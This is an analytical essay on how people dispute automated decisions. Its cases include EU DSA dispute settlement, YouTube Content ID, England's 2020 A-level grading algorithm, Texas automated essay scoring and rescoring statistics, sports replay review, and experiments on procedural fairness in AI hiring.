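But the Centre could examine very few suspensions. More than 5,000 eligible disputes were about suspended accounts, and platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them, or under 3%. When a platform does not send the material within 30 days, the Centre may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour, without judging whether the post broke the rules. If the post is still online, the Centre can sometimes follow the user's link to it instead.

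Of the Centre's 10,285 decisions, 7,378 were defaults. Counting these as mistakes by the platforms would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%. The same caution applies to User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, which found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights, reports that 66% of the body's decisions on restricted content rested on missing information, and that nearly all of those were decided in the user's favour.

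Default decisions are not binding, so a user who wins one stays suspended unless the platform chooses to restore the account. The Centre reports weekly messages from frustrated users. Even a decision on the merits may change nothing. After the Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the Centre reviewed 20 racist comments on Instagram and found that all of them should come down, but several were still up when it published its report. TikTok's final treatment of content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's did in only about 13%.

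### From the post to the procedure

In October 2026, Instagram deactivated the account of "No Kings", a US protest movement, on the day of its nationwide demonstrations. Meta said its AI had flagged the account as a possible bot because of unusual activity. The company restored the account some hours later and apologised, but the organisers accused it of censorship (Ballweber, 2026, *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte*). Both sides now agreed that the account should have been online, but they disagreed about why it had been deactivated.

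In less famous cases, the argument often moves to the evidence. When the Centre asks for the last post that led to a suspension, platforms sometimes say they cannot find it, or send only the user's short profile biography. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain their reasons or attach evidence.

Meta has since promised a text box and room for up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 the Commission made the promises binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Within days, a new complaint came from Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored and wants Meta to explain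 who will look at the files and how much of that work it will automate (Ströbele Romero, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026).

Other disputes are about jurisdiction. User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside the DSA's dispute rules. YouTube maintains that the DSA does not cover its comments. The Appeals Centre applies only platforms' own terms, so it turns away anyone who argues that a post is illegal. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026) opened in September to hear such cases.

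The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which the European Commission ordered, groups the system's problems into five areas: which decisions are eligible, how platforms and dispute bodies exchange information, whether users hear about the bodies, who pays, and whether platforms carry out the bodies' decisions. None of the five is about whether a particular post broke a rule. That fits the view that automation moves disputes rather than settling them, though the study examined the procedure and so was bound to find procedural problems. Human moderators' decisions can also lead to these arguments. Automation contributes mainly through scale, since no platform could make millions of decisions a day without software.

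The platforms have their own complaints. YouTube had sent the Appeals Centre no content by August 2025, and a spokesperson said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, Black Belt News Network reported. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first material, so that dispute, at least, was partly fixable. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, a group set up by technology companies, warned of inconsistent decisions, abuse and rising costs, and asked regulators for clearer rules on sharing information, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). Ten dispute bodies also asked for guidance, in their case on admissibility, in the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector*.

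The platforms' best argument is about fees. Users pay nothing, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026), which draws on the partnership's work with platforms, argues that this rewards quantity over quality. It cites a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that influenced the law. In that experiment, outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate, but complainants had to pay a fee, refunded only if they won, and platforms had to obey the ruling. The final law dropped the requirement to obey and made the fee optional. Competition between the dispute bodies then drove the fee to zero.

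The reasoning about baseball challenges also shows what a fee for losing an appeal would do. If the fee were €10, a user who values a suspended account at €90 should appeal when the chance of winning is above 10%. Someone who would pay €5 to have one hateful comment removed should appeal only when the chance is above 67%. The fee would therefore deter weak cases, as the platforms hope, but it would also deter people with good cases about small harms, including many who report abuse aimed at somebody else.

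### When reporting abuse gets nowhere

Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid tested how the system works for people who report illegal posts. It reported 301 items that its lawyers considered illegal, filed 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to outside bodies. The success rate of its complaints about platforms' decisions fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025.

If the complaints were split about evenly between the two years, successes fell from roughly 16 to five. HateAid says its results are not representative because it chose the material by hand and through its counselling service. The figures also can't be compared directly with the Commission's 30%, which covers restrictions on users' own content and accounts.

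The drop varied by platform. Facebook accepted 37.5% of HateAid's complaints in 2024 and 6% in 2025, while Instagram went from 33% to none and TikTok from 19% to none. X's rate rose slightly, from 18% to 21%. Meta had loosened its own rules on hateful content in January 2025, but that should have made no difference to posts that are illegal anyway. Facebook also handled complaints faster, taking more than a week for half of them in 2024 but less than three days for 94% of them in 2025. More automation would explain both the faster handling and the extra refusals, but so would giving moderators less time for each case. HateAid's complaints may also have become slightly harder to win, because platforms removed a little more content after the first report in 2025, leaving fewer easy cases.

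### What does it mean when nobody appeals?

If users appeal only about one decision in a hundred, the other 99 may look settled, and many probably are. A spammer who loses an account has little reason to argue, and a shop may not care about a listing that was in the wrong place.

Ignorance is another explanation. The Appeals Centre's chief executive writes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) that most people in the EU did not know the first outside bodies existed when they opened in 2024. The Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Worse moderation is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The Centre had also begun to cover Instagram and suspended accounts, and campaign groups had learned to use it.

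Users also abandoned 27% of the reports they started through the channel for illegal content, according to research by the organisation das NETTZ cited by HateAid. They often did so because they felt overwhelmed or did not know how to go on. On Facebook and Instagram, such a report used to take 11 to 20 clicks. Meta has agreed to put the reporting tool within two clicks.

A platform could tell these explanations apart by having people recheck a random sample of unappealed decisions and asking the affected users why they didn't appeal. If the sample contained few mistakes, the lack of appeals would mostly mean that the decisions were right.

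YouTube's Content ID has the same problem on a larger scale, but its figures, unusually, separate decisions made by software from those made by people. The system compares uploaded videos with files from copyright holders and makes a claim when it finds a match. In 2025 it handled a record 2.5 billion claims, 14% more than the year before. Disputes remained rare, and uploaders won most of them, according to Van der Sar (2026), in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

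In 2024, uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims and 1.13% of manual ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. TorrentFreak suggests that human intervention triggers more complaints. Another possible explanation is that software catches the obvious copies and leaves the doubtful ones to people. Since the two groups of claims differ, the gap doesn't show that uploaders trust the software more.

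Uploaders won over 65% of the disputes in 2024, but no neutral reviewer decided them. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the copyright holder who made the claim reviews the dispute first, and that the claim expires if the holder does not reply within 30 days. Google's *Transparency Report* attributes such wins to claimants who dropped the claim or did not answer in time. An uploader can also win even when the software recognised the song correctly, for example because she had a licence.

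Uploaders also have a financial reason not to dispute claims. In over 90% of claims in 2024, the copyright holder left the video up and took advertising revenue from it. If a video earns only a few cents, a dispute is not worth the trouble even if the claim is wrong. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that unhappy users cannot express their dissatisfaction by leaving either, because in practice there is no alternative to YouTube.

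Few disputed copyright claims on YouTube lead to a formal takedown notice. In the first half of 2021, uploaders disputed 3.7 million claims, and 60% of those disputes ended in their favour at the first stage, according to Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report*. In the other 1.5 million or so, the copyright holder stood by the claim. The uploader could then appeal, which forced the copyright holder to either file a takedown notice or drop the claim. Only 38,864 disputes led to a takedown notice. In the rest, either the copyright holder backed down or the uploader stopped, perhaps because they accepted the claim or feared a takedown, which counts as a strike against the channel.

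## What do people dispute when a machine grades students?

In 2020, a statistical model in England produced grades for exams that nobody had sat. Students had no exam scripts that could be reread, so they argued about the model, including whether it was designed to do the right thing. In Texas, software has scored students' written answers since December 2023, and anyone who doubts a score can ask for a person to reread the essay.

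### Grades for an exam nobody sat

English schools closed in March 2020, and the government cancelled that summer's exams, including A-levels, which students take at about 18 and which decide many university places. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, then used a model to keep the results close to those of earlier years, as the education secretary had asked.

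Ofqual had a reason not to accept the teachers' grades unchanged, since they would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.8% to 13.9%, according to the Economics Observatory. Most teachers had probably given borderline students the benefit of the doubt, which is reasonable for one student but raises national results when teachers do it across the country.

For each grade in a large enough class, the model calculated the share of students who should get it:

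P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

- C is the share of the school's earlier students, usually over three years, who got that grade in the subject.
- q is the share of this year's class that would be expected to get it, judging by their GCSEs (the exams taken at 16) and by how GCSE results relate to A-level results nationally.
- p is the same expected share for the school's earlier students.
- r is the share of this year's class whose GCSE results could be found.

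Multiplying out the brackets gives C − rC + rC + rq − rp, which reduces to P = C + r(q − p). The model therefore started from the school's past results and adjusted them if this year's class had done better or worse at GCSE than earlier classes. Teachers' predicted grades do not appear in the formula.

Suppose a class has 25 students, and 10% of the school's earlier students got the top grade. GCSE results are available for 80% of the class, and they suggest a top grade for 20% of this class and 12% of the earlier students. Then P = 10% + 0.8 × (20% − 12%) = 16.4%, or about four students.

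The teachers' ranking decided which four students got the top grade. According to the Economics Observatory, the model turned each rank into a percentage by subtracting a half and dividing by the size of the class. The fourth student is at 3.5/25, or 14%, and gets the top grade, while the fifth is at 18% and doesn't. Ofqual could then shift the grade boundaries slightly to get the national totals right.

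The fifth-ranked student might have missed out on a top grade because of the results of earlier students she had never met. If the 75 students in the previous three classes had earned two more top grades, P would have risen to 19.1%, enough for her to get one too. Her classmates' GCSE results also affected P. If one of them had been ill during his GCSEs and that had lowered q from 20% to 16%, P would have fallen to 13.2% and the fourth-ranked student would have lost the top grade.

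Rounding caused problems for the lowest-ranked students. If the formula set the share of U grades at 3% in a class of 25, that would be three-quarters of one student. The last-ranked student is at 98%, inside the bottom 3%, so the model would fail him whatever his teachers had predicted. Paulden, in *A cutting re-mark*, points out that this could happen even at schools with no history of low grades, because the GCSE adjustment could create a small share of U grades by itself.

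The model treated small classes differently because three years of results from a few students are a poor guide to how the next few will do. In classes of up to about five, students received their teachers' grades. Between five and 15, the model blended those grades with its own, and above 15 it gave the teachers' grades no weight. A and A* grades rose most at private schools because the teachers' grades were generous and private schools tend to have small classes.

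### How many grades were wrong?

When the A-level results came out on 13 August 2020, the model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.2%. Many of the teachers' grades were too high, so these percentages don't measure how often the model was wrong. But about 1,400 results were at least three grades below the teachers' predictions, and the Economics Observatory thinks the model was probably wrong about those.

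Ofqual tested its model against real exam grades from an earlier year. Duong reports in *How bad were Ofqual's grades* that the model got almost 35% of A-level Biology grades wrong in a class of 49 and 45% in a class of 24. In French it got about half wrong. Nearly 62% of A-level classes in 2019 had fewer than 50 students, so these error rates were typical.

The true figures may have been worse. Teachers had not ranked their students in earlier years, so Ofqual ranked them by their exam results. Paulden objects that this gave the model part of the answer. Teachers would sometimes have ranked the exam's top scorer third.

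Ofqual preferred a different measure, the share of grades within one grade of the right answer. Its head of research, Michelle Meadows, told MPs in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020) that this share was 98% for A-levels in a typical subject, well above the usual benchmark of 90%. Both sets of figures can be correct, because nearly all the errors were of a single grade. But an error that the regulator counts as acceptable can still matter to an applicant, since a student who needs AAA for a university place may lose it with AAB.

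Some errors followed a pattern. The three-year average held down grades at improving schools. Paulden also describes an imaginary school whose students usually do a full grade better at A-level than their GCSEs predict. When the school has an unusually strong class, the formula adds the extra high grades at the level the GCSEs predict rather than the level the school normally reaches, so the school's advantage shrinks from a full grade to about two-thirds of one.

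MPs also asked whether the model was biased against poorer students. Robert Halfon, who chaired the committee, quoted Education Department figures comparing the model's grades with the teachers' grades. The model had cut the share of students with a C or better by 10.4 percentage points in lower socioeconomic groups and 8.3 points in higher ones. Meadows replied that only the final grade affects a student's life. Ofqual had compared final grades by socioeconomic status, ethnicity and gender, and found the same small changes between groups as in any other year.

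Both claims can be true, because Halfon compared the final grades with teachers' predictions, while Meadows compared them with earlier results. If teachers had been more optimistic about poorer students, the model would have cut those students' grades more without changing the gap between groups. Similarly, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, could say that the model reduced private schools' advantage because he was comparing it with accepting every teacher's grade. Halfon's figures are therefore weak evidence of bias against a group. But Ofqual's analysis of groups could not rule out unfairness to an individual, such as an exceptional student at a school with poor past results.

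### What is there to appeal about?

Ofqual knew that the model would misjudge some outstanding students, and it had flagged about 0.2% of results as possible anomalies. Taylor told the MPs that lawyers had advised against adding rules to correct these results, since any such rule would be arbitrary. Ofqual left these cases to appeals.

The grounds for appeal were narrow. *A-Levels 2020* (Cuthbert, 2020), written just before results day, explains that a school could at first appeal only if somebody had used the wrong data or made an administrative mistake. A week before the results, Ofqual also allowed appeals from schools that had expected a very different pattern of grades from that of earlier years. Students could not appeal by themselves unless they alleged bias or discrimination. Cuthbert objected that a student with an unfair grade would lose an appeal as long as Ofqual had followed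 its own rules.

Taylor defended the limits on appeals by asking, "what is it that you are appealing about?" In a normal year, an examiner can look at the script again. In 2020, a student thought she would have got a B, her teacher had predicted a C, and she had written nothing under exam conditions to show who was right. A more generous appeals process would not have supplied that evidence.

Shortly before results day, the government promised appeals based on mock exams, which schools set for practice. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August and took them down that night after the education secretary objected. According to Taylor, the plan was on course to give 85% to 90% of students their teachers' grades and leave out the few who had no mock result to use. On 17 August, four days after the results, the government gave every student the teacher's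 grade unless the model's was higher.

### Was the model aiming at the right thing?

The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Paulden, however, describes the algorithm as a series of steps that people wrote by hand, without machine learning, and says it mostly worked as they had designed it to.

Taylor told the MPs that a better algorithm would not have made the results fair. He asked them to imagine 1,000 students who each had an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would have a bad day and get a B. The model had to give 200 of them Bs without any bad days to determine which 200, and all 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A students.

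Even a model that predicted the number of As perfectly would have this problem. An exam picks the 200 by what they write on the day, while the model picked them by their class rank and their school's record. Cuthbert made this kind of complaint when he wrote that students were competing with their own classmates for a fixed number of grades, which the model set using past students' results at their school. A student could accept every number in the formula and still object to being graded this way.

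Supporters of the model also argued that accepting teachers' grades is unfair because it rewards students whose teachers were optimistic. It also hurts students who took the exams in other years and now compete for the same university places. Taylor distinguished two ideas of fairness and said that the model served the one that compares schools and groups. He conceded that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever accept the results.

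After the model was removed, complaints continued but shifted from the model to the teachers. One committee member, David Simmonds, said he was getting far more letters about the effects of the reversal than about the original A-level results. Duong notes that some schools had lowered their predictions to look more like earlier years. Their students were now stuck with those grades and perhaps had no way to appeal.

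### How Texas scores an essay

In Texas, a machine grades written answers on the state's standardised tests, known as STAAR. The tests help decide whether high school students graduate, and they count towards each school's A to F rating. After a redesign in 2023, the tests had six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, estimated that using only human scorers would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

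According to The Texas Tribune and the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading tests, scoring works roughly like this:

1. People score a sample of about 3,000 answers, and a second round of human scoring follows.
2. A contractor trains the software to give the scores that people gave, using features such as spelling, sentence variety and meaning.
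3. During the test, the software scores every answer. Some essays get an automatic zero, including those of eight words or fewer and those copied mostly from the reading passage.
4. People score a random tenth of the answers. They also score those the software marks as unusual and those in which it has the least confidence. If a person scores an answer, the person's score counts.
5. The contractor retrains the software on some of the new human scores and runs it on all the answers again.

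In spring 2024, people scored 28.2% of the 9.7 million answers on the reading tests. The low-confidence rule sends doubtful answers to a person, who doesn't know what score the machine gave.

Two readers each give an essay up to three points for ideas and up to two for spelling, grammar and punctuation. Their scores are added, so the maximum is ten, and the software combines two models in the same way. An essay that gets zero for ideas automatically gets zero for language too.

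### Where did the zeros come from?

In December 2023, when the software first scored the tests, more written answers received zeros. Superintendents across Texas complained, according to NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system*. Lori Rapp, who ran the Lewisville district, told The Texas Tribune that she could not tell whether the test question or the software was to blame.

The agency blamed the rubric, the written criteria for scoring an answer. In December 2022, a student could get a zero only by leaving the answer blank. Under the redesigned test, an essay that answers the question can still get a zero if it has no real structure or evidence. The agency also pointed out that most students who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score. That would also have been true the previous December, so it explains a rise only if the mix of students changed.

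The rubric and the scorer both changed between those two Decembers, so comparing the two months cannot show which change caused the zeros. The random tenth of answers that people also score is much better evidence, because the software and a person score the same essay. In the spring 2024 sample, the software's average essay score was higher than the human average in four of the eight grades and lower in the other four. The averages never differed by more than about a fifth of a point out of ten, so the software was not noticeably harsher than people, at least that spring.

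The comparison leaves out essays that got an automatic code, which account for many of the zeros. In third grade, 9.6% of essays were too short to score and another 5.4% were mostly copied, so about one essay in seven got a zero with no human reading it. A person would probably have given most of them a zero as well. But the agency chose the cut-offs of eight words and 80% copied text, and a parent could object to them without claiming that the software had misread anything.

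### What do the rescoring figures show?

A parent or district that doubts a score can pay $50 to have a person rescore the answer. The agency refunds or waives the fee if the score goes up, and rescoring can't lower a score.

By late July 2025, Texas districts and parents had asked for about 21,600 rescores that year, and nearly 6,200 scores, or 28%, had changed, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Dallas ISD had submitted 5,420 tests, and 35% came back with higher scores. The year before, it had submitted over 4,600 answers, and 43% had gained points. The district's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, said that one time might be an outlier but that she considered two a pattern. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 scores rose, and seven students who had failed English passed after rescoring.

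This pattern could arise even if the software were as good as a human scorer. Suppose a second scorer, no better than the first, rereads 1,000 essays and would give 200 of them a higher score and 200 a lower one.

| Second score | Essays | Points gained if scores can rise or fall | Points gained if scores can only rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point higher | 200 | +200 | +200 |
| The same | 600 | 0 | 0 |
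| One point lower | 200 | −200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0 | +200 |

Under the Texas rule, 20% of the scores go up and none go down, although neither scorer is harsher or more accurate than the other. The real random sample from 2024 is similar. The software's score for ideas or for language differed from the final human score in about 40% to 50% of essays, and since the averages were so close, roughly half of those differences would have favoured the student. Applying the rule to randomly chosen essays might therefore have raised either score in 20% to 25% of cases.

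Districts send in the scores that surprise them, such as a zero for a good writer, rather than choosing at random. This should push the success rate higher still, so an overturn rate of 28% is unremarkable. That figure does not measure how often scores are wrong overall.

The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by four points or more out of ten. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted went up. For an essay to gain four points, its score for ideas or for language has to rise by at least two. In the 2024 sample of third-grade essays, gaps that large appeared in only about 7% of the scores for each. Dallas chose essays whose scores looked wrong, which explains some of the increases, but selection could explain them all only if Dallas was very good at spotting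 wrong scores. Elizalde asked what had happened in third grade, and nobody seems to have published an answer. It would help to know how many of these essays had received an automatic zero.

*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests nearly tripled in 2026, to 64,489, and that the agency raised more than 13,300 reading scores. The share of requests that led to a higher score fell from 28% to about 21%. That drop would fit with districts becoming less selective, and Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributed the increase in requests to superintendents telling each other about the process. If districts paid $50 for each of the roughly 51,000 unchanged scores, those requests cost them about $2.6 million.

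By the agency's count, requests had already risen nearly eightfold in 2025, from 2,758 in 2024. But Dallas says that it alone asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers in 2024. The agency and Dallas are presumably counting different things, so that earlier rise may be smaller than it appears.

Menchaca also reports that software had given 58% of the scores that the agency raised in 2026, and people had given 42%. But the software scores nearly three-quarters of the answers. If people scored 28% of the answers, as in 2024, a score from a person was nearly twice as likely to be raised as one from the software. This doesn't show that people are worse at scoring, because they get the answers that are difficult for the software to score. But it's strong evidence that the arguments over rescoring are largely about how hard essays are to score, and that going back to human scorers would not end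 them.

About 27,200 students gained credit from another correction in 2026, The Texas Tribune reported in September. Experts had reviewed very short typed answers and accepted, for example, "ferst" for "first". The agency's essay-scoring software had not graded any of those answers.

Massachusetts had a clearer failure in 2025, when automated scoring misgraded about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays. The error rate was below one in 500, about the same as the proportion of results that Ofqual had flagged as possible anomalies. A teacher found the mistake because she could compare the scores with the essays, which no teacher in England could do in 2020. New Jersey adopted automated essay scoring in 2026.

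### What the Texas courts decided

Texas districts went to court twice over the state's school ratings, and only the second case was about automated scoring. In the first, more than 120 districts argued that the state had raised its standards for college readiness without enough notice. In the second, filed in August 2024, five districts, later joined by 28 others, argued that the state could not base ratings on scores from unreliable software. A trial judge blocked the 2024 ratings. In July 2025 the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals lifted the block and dismissed the case (*Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*, 2025).

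The districts lost partly because they brought no testing expert. Their administrators described results that surprised them, such as an eight-point drop in fifth-grade science. The state brought members of its advisory panel, including Harvard professor Andrew Ho, who said the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement rather than a fault in the scoring. The fifth-graders of 2024 had been in first grade when the pandemic closed their schools. The court added that somebody will always find a few answers that look outrageous among more than 100 million.

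But the court could find that the education commissioner had stayed within his powers without deciding whether the software was accurate. It was enough that an independent panel had found the test valid and reliable, as state law requires, and that the law does not mention grading by hand or by machine. The court said that courts can rule on whether the rating system is legal, "not whether it is wise or fair". A dissenting judge would have let the districts look for more evidence first.

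The ruling settled who had the authority to use the software, and the state could publish its ratings, but the districts still did not trust the scores, as the following year's requests show. They keep trying because the stakes are high. The Austin Chronicle reports that rescoring raised the results of 38 schools in Arlington, some by a whole letter grade. A school that fails five years in a row can trigger a state takeover of its district. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy quoted in the same article, does not think the rescoring figures prove that automated grading lowers scores. He thinks the real question is whether people believe anyone will keep checking the software over time.

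Rescoring also favours some students over others. At the Dallas high school where 22 scores rose, the district paid for the rescoring. The principal, Ben Jones, doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on a rescore themselves.

### When the markers disagree

The Texas court pointed out in its ruling that rescoring can show whether a person and the software agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. The point is fair but awkward for the agency, which trains the software to match human scores, tests it against them, and replaces its score whenever a person gives a different one. Because the agency uses human scoring as the standard at every stage, it can hardly treat a human score as just another opinion when a district asks for a rescore.

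Human scorers are a somewhat inconsistent standard for judging the software. In the 2024 sample, two human scorers gave an essay exactly the same score for ideas (0 to 3) 60% to 69% of the time, and for language (0 to 2) 66% to 74% of the time. Each of the software's two models agreed with a human scorer about as often as the two people agreed with each other. On one-point questions, where students only had to rewrite a sentence or two, people agreed at least 90% of the time.

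Ho told the court that the software does better than a second human reader would. This is possible even though the software learned everything from people. One scorer may be tired or dislike a certain style, but software trained on thousands of scores learns what scorers typically give, and individual quirks partly cancel out. But any bias that most scorers share would remain, and it could never show up in agreement figures. Using language models to grade other models' answers has the same problem.

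England's ordinary exams have the same problem. Ofqual regularly checks how often a grade would change if a different senior examiner marked the work. Duong quotes Ofqual's 2020 report, which found that a grade in the 2018 exams had a 96% chance of matching the one a senior examiner would have given in Maths, 74% in Economics and 61% in English Language. One MP suggested that up to a quarter of all grades might go up on a second marking, and Taylor reminded him that some grades are too high as well.

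Meadows told the committee that Ofqual had taken some comfort from these figures, because the model was about as accurate as normal marking. Duong drew the opposite conclusion from the same report, in which the model's grades had only a 50% to 75% chance of being right. He argued that for classes of fewer than 50, the model was clearly worse than an exam in most A-level subjects.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the model because Ofqual tested it against actual exam grades, which contain marking errors. A model that always predicted the grade a senior examiner would give would still have matched only 61% of the actual English Language grades. But the test also gave the model the students' true ranking, which made it look better. Nobody can say how far these two effects cancel out. Even if they cancelled out exactly, there would still be an important difference between marking error and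 prediction error, because a student who suspects a marking error can ask someone to look at her script again.

Grades and ratings also hide the uncertainty in scores. A borderline essay becomes a pass or a fail, and a district with 79 points gets a C while one with 80 gets a B. In September 2026, the review of short typed answers raised the Southwest district near San Antonio from 79 to 80. Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district in West Texas, told The Dallas Morning News that the state's rating system makes no allowance for error in the scores. She sent in 79 tests for rescoring in 2025, and about 37% came back higher. A tolerance band would help a district just below a boundary but, as in cricket, would create a new boundary nearby.

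## What makes people accept a machine's decision?

Texas school districts kept asking for rescores after losing their court case over essay-scoring software, so a final ruling did not make them accept the scores. People who do stop disputing a machine's decisions may believe it is accurate, or think it followed a fair procedure even if it got their case wrong. They may also have seen for themselves that the verdict matched the event, or they may have no way to object.

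These causes often occur together. A baseball player who challenges a strike gets an accurate measurement, a review that he asked for, a picture of the pitch and a ruling he cannot appeal. Ejections fell after baseball introduced challenges, but the number of ejections cannot show which of these calmed people down. A league would need to know, because a better camera will not help much if players mainly wanted to be able to ask for a review. Experiments can vary one cause at a time, though most use imaginary decisions about jobs, loans or online posts.

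### The umpire's authority and the umpire's view

Harry Collins's 2010 paper on umpiring discusses two advantages that match officials traditionally had. The first is the authority to decide the outcome. When a cricket umpire gives a batter out, the batter is out, whatever the ball did. The second is a better view, since the umpire stands close to the play and is trained to judge it. Together, these advantages made it reasonable to accept a call without checking it, because a spectator in the back row could hardly claim to have seen more.

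Television has taken away match officials' better view of play but left them the authority to decide. Viewers at home now question calls that once only the players and, in some sports, the crowd would have disputed, according to Cardiff University's summary of the paper. For Collins, justice has to be visible, and it isn't when every viewer can see that a final decision is wrong.

Collins's remedy is to give officials the same replays as the viewers and let the original call stand unless a replay quickly shows that it was wrong. He wants to remove obvious injustices rather than achieve perfect accuracy. By that standard, some accurate rulings look like mistakes. In January 2019 goal-line technology denied Liverpool a goal against Manchester City because the ball was 11.2 mm short of completely crossing the line. Collins, who told his readers that he supports Liverpool, argued that anyone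 watching the replay would have given the goal, and that the technology had created a sense of injustice instead of removing one.

Calandrillo and Davison (2017) put accuracy first. In *Standards of Review in Law and Sports*, they argue that deferring to the original call undermines accuracy and justice, although they accept that adjudicators must also be quick and give people certainty. Suppose officials review ten calls and judge from the replays that each one is 70% likely to be wrong. If they need near certainty to change a call, all ten stand and about seven are wrong. If they choose the more likely answer instead, they overturn all ten and only about three of the new decisions are wrong.

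Collins's reply is good when no replay shows the mistake, because spectators don't resent an error they can't see. It is much weaker for these ten calls, because viewers can see that each was probably wrong, and officials are telling them that "probably" is not enough. Football's review panel creates the same grievance when it rules that a penalty was wrong but not clearly wrong. Sharper cameras also keep making more errors visible, so a rule based on what viewers can see has to keep changing.

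One small piece of evidence supports Collins's restraint. Behavioral Scientist's *How Soccer’s Video Assistant Referee (VAR) Influences Belief in Human Referees’ Competence* (2018) describes an experiment in which members of a US online panel watched three possible penalties from that year's World Cup. Over 70% of a control group agreed on the right decision in two of the clips, and the group split evenly on the third. A separate group imagined that the referee had either made a single decision or used video to confirm or overturn his first one.

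In the clear cases, overturning a mistake was better for the referee's reputation than leaving it, but people still thought less of him than if he had been right the first time. In the evenly split case, overturning the call made him seem less competent whichever way he finally decided. These results are preliminary and were published without a sample size or effect sizes, and only one clip was ambiguous. They also concern people's opinion of the referee, and a fan could think him incompetent for changing his mind and still accept the new decision.

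### What is an appeal worth?

Accuracy and visibility don't cover how the decision-maker treats people. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises the psychologist Tom Tyler's theory of procedural justice, which holds that people accept decisions when they have a say, the decision-maker is neutral and respectful, and they get an explanation they can understand. An appeal, for example, may matter either because it corrects mistakes or because it shows people that the institution takes them seriously.

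The best recent test of these accounts is *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). The researchers showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The researchers varied each system's features independently, including the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

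| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that applicants chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
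| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Accuracy clearly matters, but adding a human had about as much effect as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. The audit ranked last, probably because it gives rejected applicants nothing they can use. New York City's law on hiring software requires an audit and a notice explaining how to request an alternative process, but it does not require employers to offer that process.

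The value applicants placed on an appeal hardly changed between error rates of 10% and 30%, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than three points in either direction. If applicants valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, its value should have roughly tripled, from about 8 points to about 23 if the average is 15.6. This assumes that human reviewers would reverse a fixed share of wrongful rejections, which are three times as common at the higher error rate.

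This is good evidence against the simplest version of the error-correction account, but it does not prove that applicants want respect. They may have doubted that a company with a bad system would run a good appeal, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than stated. They may also have favored each desirable feature without thinking about how one affected another. Unlike real appeals, the appeals in the experiment required no time or effort.

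### A human who decides and a human who checks

Applicants cared much less about exactly what the human did. They preferred the system in which AI only made suggestions to the one in which AI screened applicants first by just three points, even though a person would see the applications that the AI would reject only if it made suggestions. This preference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common, though we would expect it to if people want a human mainly to catch the machine's mistakes.

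In an earlier experiment, Yurrita et al. (2023) asked 267 people to judge how fairly a bank had handled a fictional customer's loan application, which it had rejected. In some versions an algorithm made every decision, and in others a bank employee checked the cases in which the algorithm had low confidence. The employee's involvement made no detectable difference to how fair people thought the procedure was, and the data favoured no effect over some effect by about seven to one.

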